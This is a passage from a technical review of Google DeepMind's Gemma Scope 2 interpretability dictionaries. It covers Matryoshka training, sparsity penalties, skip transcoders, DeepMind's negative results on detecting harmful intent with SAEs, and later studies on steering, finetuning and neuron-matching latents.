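For steering, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream SAEs at these four layers, with 262K latents and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. Only these layers have medium-L0 SAEs, so steering at any other layer means choosing between an L0 of about 10 and one of about 100. For circuit tracing, the announcement recommends the transcoders that cover every layer, with a width of 16K if compute is limited.

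No single-layer dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 has a target L0 above 150, so researchers who suspect that a sparse dictionary has mixed several concepts into one latent can't repeat an edit at an L0 of 200. *Sparse but Wrong* favoured that value for Gemma 2 2B, though the best value for Gemma 3 may be different.

### DeepMind's doubts about SAEs

In March 2025, nine months before Gemma Scope 2 was released, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post about negative results. They reasoned that SAEs, if they were a big step forward, should help with some task that people care about for other reasons. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the prompt contains a jailbreak, from the layer 20 activations of the Gemma 2 9B chat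 model.

The training prompts were harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and wrapped others in a harmless task, such as counting the words. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and wrappers.

Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe on the whole activation handled unfamiliar prompts better than a classifier that uses only a few latents. They had expected the reverse, because a classifier with few latents has less room to pick up accidental cues. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A classifier on about 20 latents could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

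They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. On familiar prompts it scored only 0.002 below the probe on the real activation, but on unfamiliar ones, 0.048 below. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the error term, which clamping a latent can't change.

The SAE did help the team debug the data. Only one of the two datasets, Alpaca, contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed such cues, which presumably improved the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could detect spurious cues about as well.

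Marks, first author on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that this was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not make a sparse classifier generalize better. He preferred tests like SHIFT, in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to decide which to remove. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well on the SHIFT task, which makes SHIFT's success less impressive.

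Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that the decision was based on several failures together, including the low steering scores on AxBench and the weak unlearning results of Farrell and colleagues. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

Marks is right that the experiment can't distinguish a bad dictionary from a concept that has no simple form. It is also a test of detection, and the steering experiments showed that a latent can detect a concept well without causing it. The information lost in the reconstruction is more relevant to editing, because it shows that these dictionaries left out part of a concept that people would want to control.

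The announcement of Gemma Scope 2 acknowledges the change of priorities and presents the dictionaries as a tool for other researchers. This fits the March post, which predicted that SAEs would remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. The technical paper also emphasizes tracing circuits and debugging models more than new SAE designs. Several of its training changes come directly from the post's experiments or from work that the post praised.

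### Finetuning on the models' own replies

Smith and colleagues suspected that the 2024 chat SAEs missed concepts specific to conversation because their training text contained no real chats. They trained new SAEs from scratch on real chats and also finetuned the existing ones. Both methods improved detection of harmful intent by about the same amount, and finetuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe.

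Gemma Scope 2 finetunes the base model's dictionaries for each Gemma 3 chat model, which takes less compute than training new ones. Google DeepMind took users' prompts from two public collections, had each chat model write replies, and finetuned the dictionaries on the resulting activations. This addresses the worry that a base dictionary lacks the latents needed to edit refusals and other behaviour learned in chat training.

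Each latent in a chat dictionary started as a particular latent in the base dictionary, so researchers can make the same edit in both models and compare the results. But a concept found only in chats can be learned only by repurposing a latent that already had another use. Smith and colleagues tried resetting a share of the latents before finetuning to make room for new concepts. The resetting made no clear difference to detection and lowered the average interpretability of the latents.

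### Matryoshka training

Ordinary training rewards absorption, in which a latent for a specific word takes over part of a general latent's job. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. They choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full width, and require the first $m$ latents to rebuild the activation unaided for every $m$ in the series. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

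$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. With few latents available, the smallest dictionary does best if it learns broad concepts. Later latents can then add detail.

The earlier example with "short" shows why this opposes absorption. The word's activation was $u_1 + u_2$, the general latent for words starting with S had a strength of $1 - \delta$, and the full dictionary's error was zero at any absorption level $\delta$. But suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent. Its error on "short" is then

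$$\lVert u_1 + u_2 - (1-\delta)\,u_1 \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2$$

which is lowest when $\delta = 0$. Absorption now has a cost, and full absorption is worthwhile only if saving one active latent lowers the loss by more than that cost.

Bussmann and colleagues first showed the effect on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent was not active on "Lily" because the name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general female-words latent was still active on the name, so ablating the general latent would affect "Lily" too.

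They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using five nested sizes. The table compares them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also scored best on the two classifier-based editing tests, as in SAEBench. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, and they took about 50 per cent longer to train.

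These figures may not carry over to Gemma Scope 2. Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK, while Google combined a version of the Matryoshka loss with JumpReLU and two new penalties. Google didn't measure absorption in its evaluation, and it lists whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve splitting as an open problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

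Nested training also gives a latent's number some meaning. In the SAEs for the 1B base model, low-numbered latents were active much more often than later ones, so someone looking for a broad concept to edit could reasonably start with the low numbers.

### Controlling how many latents are active, and how often

Because the 2024 training had no target L0, the default dictionaries for different layers have irregular L0 values, and a difference between two layers may partly reflect a difference in sparsity. Gemma Scope 2 replaces the sparsity penalty with one that is lowest at a chosen target $L^\star$:

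$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

If the target is 50, a token with either 40 or 60 active latents adds $4\lambda$ to the loss. Keeping the number of active latents near a target makes it easier to compare the same edit across layers and models. If training applies the formula token by token, as it is written, the penalty also discourages using fewer latents for a full stop than for a technical term, which would give up some of JumpReLU's flexibility.

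The new penalty doesn't make strengths comparable across dictionaries, because Google still builds a different scaling constant into each one.

A second penalty deals with latents that are active very often. L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies, so one latent active on 50 per cent of tokens adds as much to it as fifty latents active on 1 per cent each. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each frequency $p_i$:

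$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the frequency above which the second term is larger than the first. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the single frequent latent adds $3\lambda$ and the fifty rare ones together add $0.55\lambda$.

Google uses a variant of this alongside the target for L0. In a sample of 50,000 sequences, no latent in the resulting SAEs was active on more than 10% of tokens. Frequent latents are awkward to edit because ablating one changes a large share of any text. They also confuse measurements, as they did when Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of a steering vector.

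Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty is an improvement. It may split a frequent, hard-to-interpret latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Some frequent latents may also represent something real that nobody has yet understood, and if the penalty splits one of those, an editor would have to find all the pieces. They had not tested the penalty on steering or in combination with Matryoshka training.

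### Skip transcoders and finetuning on predictions

Gemma Scope's first transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than its MLP output SAEs did at the same L0. Gemma Scope 2 offers each transcoder with and without a skip connection, which is a learned matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Part of an MLP's computation is roughly linear, and a transcoder without the extra matrix has to use latents to represent that part. The matrix is also small. For the 1B model, whose activations have 1,152 numbers, it adds about 1.3 million parameters to the roughly 38 million in a transcoder of width 16K.

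At the same L0, skip connections reduced the unexplained variance for both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. They also made attribution graphs more compact in a test on one prompt for the 1B chat model. Google counted how many latents it took to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer than ordinary ones, and skip connections lowered the number for both. One prompt is weak evidence about graph size, but the reconstruction results also favor skip connections.

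A skip connection has no latents to clamp. Suppose a layer's MLP passes on part of the "Texas" direction it receives. An ordinary transcoder would need a Texas latent to reproduce this, while a skip transcoder could do so through the skip connection's matrix. The graph becomes shorter, but a researcher who searches that layer for a Texas latent may find none and have to edit an earlier layer instead.

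Google also finetuned a few dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions. If KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with the real activation and with the reconstruction, and MSE is the reconstruction error, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

The factor $\alpha$ rescales the second term to the size of the first, and training treats $\alpha$ as a constant. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two terms, with $\beta = 1$ giving them equal weight. The combined objective accounts for which errors affect the next token, which the older objective did not.

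### Latents that cover several layers

A crosscoder is an SAE that covers several layers. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder latent is computed from the activation at one of the four layers and has a decoder direction for that layer and each later one. One latent can therefore represent a concept that persists across layers, whereas separate SAEs would have a latent for it in each layer.

Editing such a latent has the same double-counting problem as editing a cross-layer transcoder, because a change to the residual stream at layer 7 persists to layer 13 unless something in between removes it.

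With Gemma Scope 2, a researcher may in many cases be able to find a concept with a crosscoder and then make a simpler edit to the related latent in a single-layer SAE. Google built the multi-layer dictionaries from latents in the single-layer ones, skipping any in later layers that resembled one it had already chosen. In one crosscoder that Google examined, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points during further training.

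Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270M and 1B models. The number of decoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, so these dictionaries require much more memory and compute for larger models.

### What Google measured

The technical paper evaluates the dictionaries by delta loss, unexplained variance, how often latents are active, and how well a language model can describe them. It also compares the size of attribution graphs. It reports no experiment that steers with a latent or ablates one. Its list of open problems includes comparing latents with steering vectors, as the 2024 list did.

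These measures are a weak guide to editing. SAEBench found that reconstruction did not reliably predict success on tasks that change latents, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Evidence that the new dictionaries are better for editing has to come from other researchers.

### Steering and ablation on Gemma 3

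In the ablation study of single-token latents described earlier, ablations on Gemma 3 1B had a significant effect in only half as many layers with Google's dictionaries as with BatchTopK ones, which is one reason for caution. Matryoshka training might explain part of the gap. If a general latent stays active on "short", the latent for that word no longer has to encode "starts with S", so ablating it removes less from the activation. The weaker effect could then mean that the dictionary separates features more cleanly. Nobody has tested this explanation.

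*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) applies latent steering to the 4B and 12B Gemma 3 chat models to try to change how they reason. Its two prompts differ only in whether they encourage step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment includes a comparison with prompting, which many steering studies lack.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* steers the 12B chat model with the three latents in layer 22 that best separated reasoning text from other text, and measures accuracy on competition mathematics and difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy is harder to raise by accident than a count of words associated with the latent. But layer 22 is not one of the four layers with medium dictionaries, and the experiment used one of the sparsest dictionaries available, with 16,384 latents. Because it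 tested only one layer and one steering strength, it can't show how well a better choice of latent would work.

Latents may also stop responding when a prompt changes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes latents that stay active when a prompt becomes part of a longer, composed prompt from those that become inactive, and includes steering tests on all five sizes of Gemma 3. Ablation and conditional clamping do nothing on a token where the latent is inactive, so an edit of either kind that was tested only on short prompts could fail on longer ones, even if the concept is still present.

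### Using a dictionary after more finetuning

People often finetune open models and might want to keep using Google's dictionaries afterward. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) examined how finetuning affects the latents. Chopra finetuned Gemma 3 1B chat separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and structured tool calls, then compared activations before and after, both directly and through Google's unchanged SAEs. The table gives cosine similarities at the end of training, with the 262K dictionaries.

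| Finetuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra describes the activations as nearly unchanged and the latents as very different, but a cosine similarity of 0.960 still leaves a perpendicular component about 28 per cent as long as the activation, which is comparable to a moderate steering edit. Latents also switch on or off when a score crosses a threshold, so a modest change in the activation can alter many of them.

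Finetuning changed layer 7 mostly along a single direction, which accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of the variance in the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest share for any one direction was between 17 and 33 per cent. In refusal training, three directions of change at layer 7 switched an unusually large number of latents, while each of the other tasks had only one such direction. Chopra concludes that safety training affects early layers more than other finetuning does.

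The study moved activations along the main directions of change and ran them through the SAE. It didn't edit latents in the running model or check what Gemma would write. If one direction does account for most of the change in layer 7, subtracting it while the model runs would test whether the finetuned behaviour depends on it.

The results suggest that edits relying on the encoder may be less reliable in a finetuned model. A conditional clamp may act on different tokens than before, and a latent's old label may no longer describe when it is active. Adding a fixed amount of a decoder direction is less affected because it doesn't use the encoder, though later layers may respond differently to that direction after finetuning.

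### Transcoder latents that match neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders, including Google's for Gemma 3, and found that many of the most active latents are close copies of the MLP neurons they were meant to replace.

In a gated MLP like Gemma's, each neuron multiplies two values:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the dot products of the MLP's input with two learned patterns, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to the sum of its two patterns if $u_i$ is positive, or to their difference if $u_i$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two possible matches for a transcoder latent. They count a match if the latent's encoder pattern and decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the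 same neuron.

In the late layers of Gemma 3, matching latents made up 5.9 per cent of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1 per cent for the 27B model, but they accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 per cent of all latent activations, respectively. On average, they activated more than ten times as often as the others.

Ye and colleagues had found few such matches in a Gemma 2 transcoder, but they set a stricter threshold, looked at a layer halfway through the model, and counted latents in the dictionary regardless of how often they were active.

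The remaining latents depended more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of the 4B model, changing only the random starting values. With 262K latents, about 20,400 had a close match in the other run, and 12,600 of those also matched a neuron. With a million latents, the number with a close match rose only to about 22,000. A direction that appears in only one training run may still steer the model, but it is a doubtful basis for claims about the steps the model normally takes.

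They also tested whether transcoders respond to small changes in the same way as the real MLP. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that predicts how a small change $\delta$ in the MLP's input changes its output, by approximately $J\delta$. For a transcoder without a skip connection, it is a sum over the active latents:

$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder pattern and $d_i$ its decoder direction. In layer 22 of the 4B model, the cosine similarity between this matrix and the real MLP's was about 0.3. The latents that match neurons reached the same value without the others, which reached only about 0.05 on their own.

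This low similarity is a serious concern for circuit tracing, because an attribution graph treats the transcoder's error terms as constants and a small edit upstream could change them a lot. However, the test covers only infinitesimal changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not measure how well the transcoders predict the effects of larger interventions.

Their ablation experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, where earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. They found transcoder latents that match those neurons, and removing the latents' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Removing other latents that wrote to the same part of the activation had no strong effect. A researcher could probably have made much the same edit on the neurons without a transcoder.

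Transcoders were still better than neurons for targeting some narrow concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder latent was active on the phrase itself in its strongest example 75.6 per cent of the time. This almost never happened with neurons. Gemma 3 4B represented "red" with three neurons that also responded to unrelated things, and transcoder latents combined a few neurons into a cleaner signal. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations.

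Editing can help settle that for a particular latent, especially if the researcher repeats the edit with a second dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 makes this easier than the 2024 release did. At the four layers with the widest choice of dictionaries, Google also published versions trained from different random seeds, for one combination of width and L0. If a latent has no counterpart in another seed's dictionary, or if editing the counterpart has a different effect, the first result may be specific to one training run.
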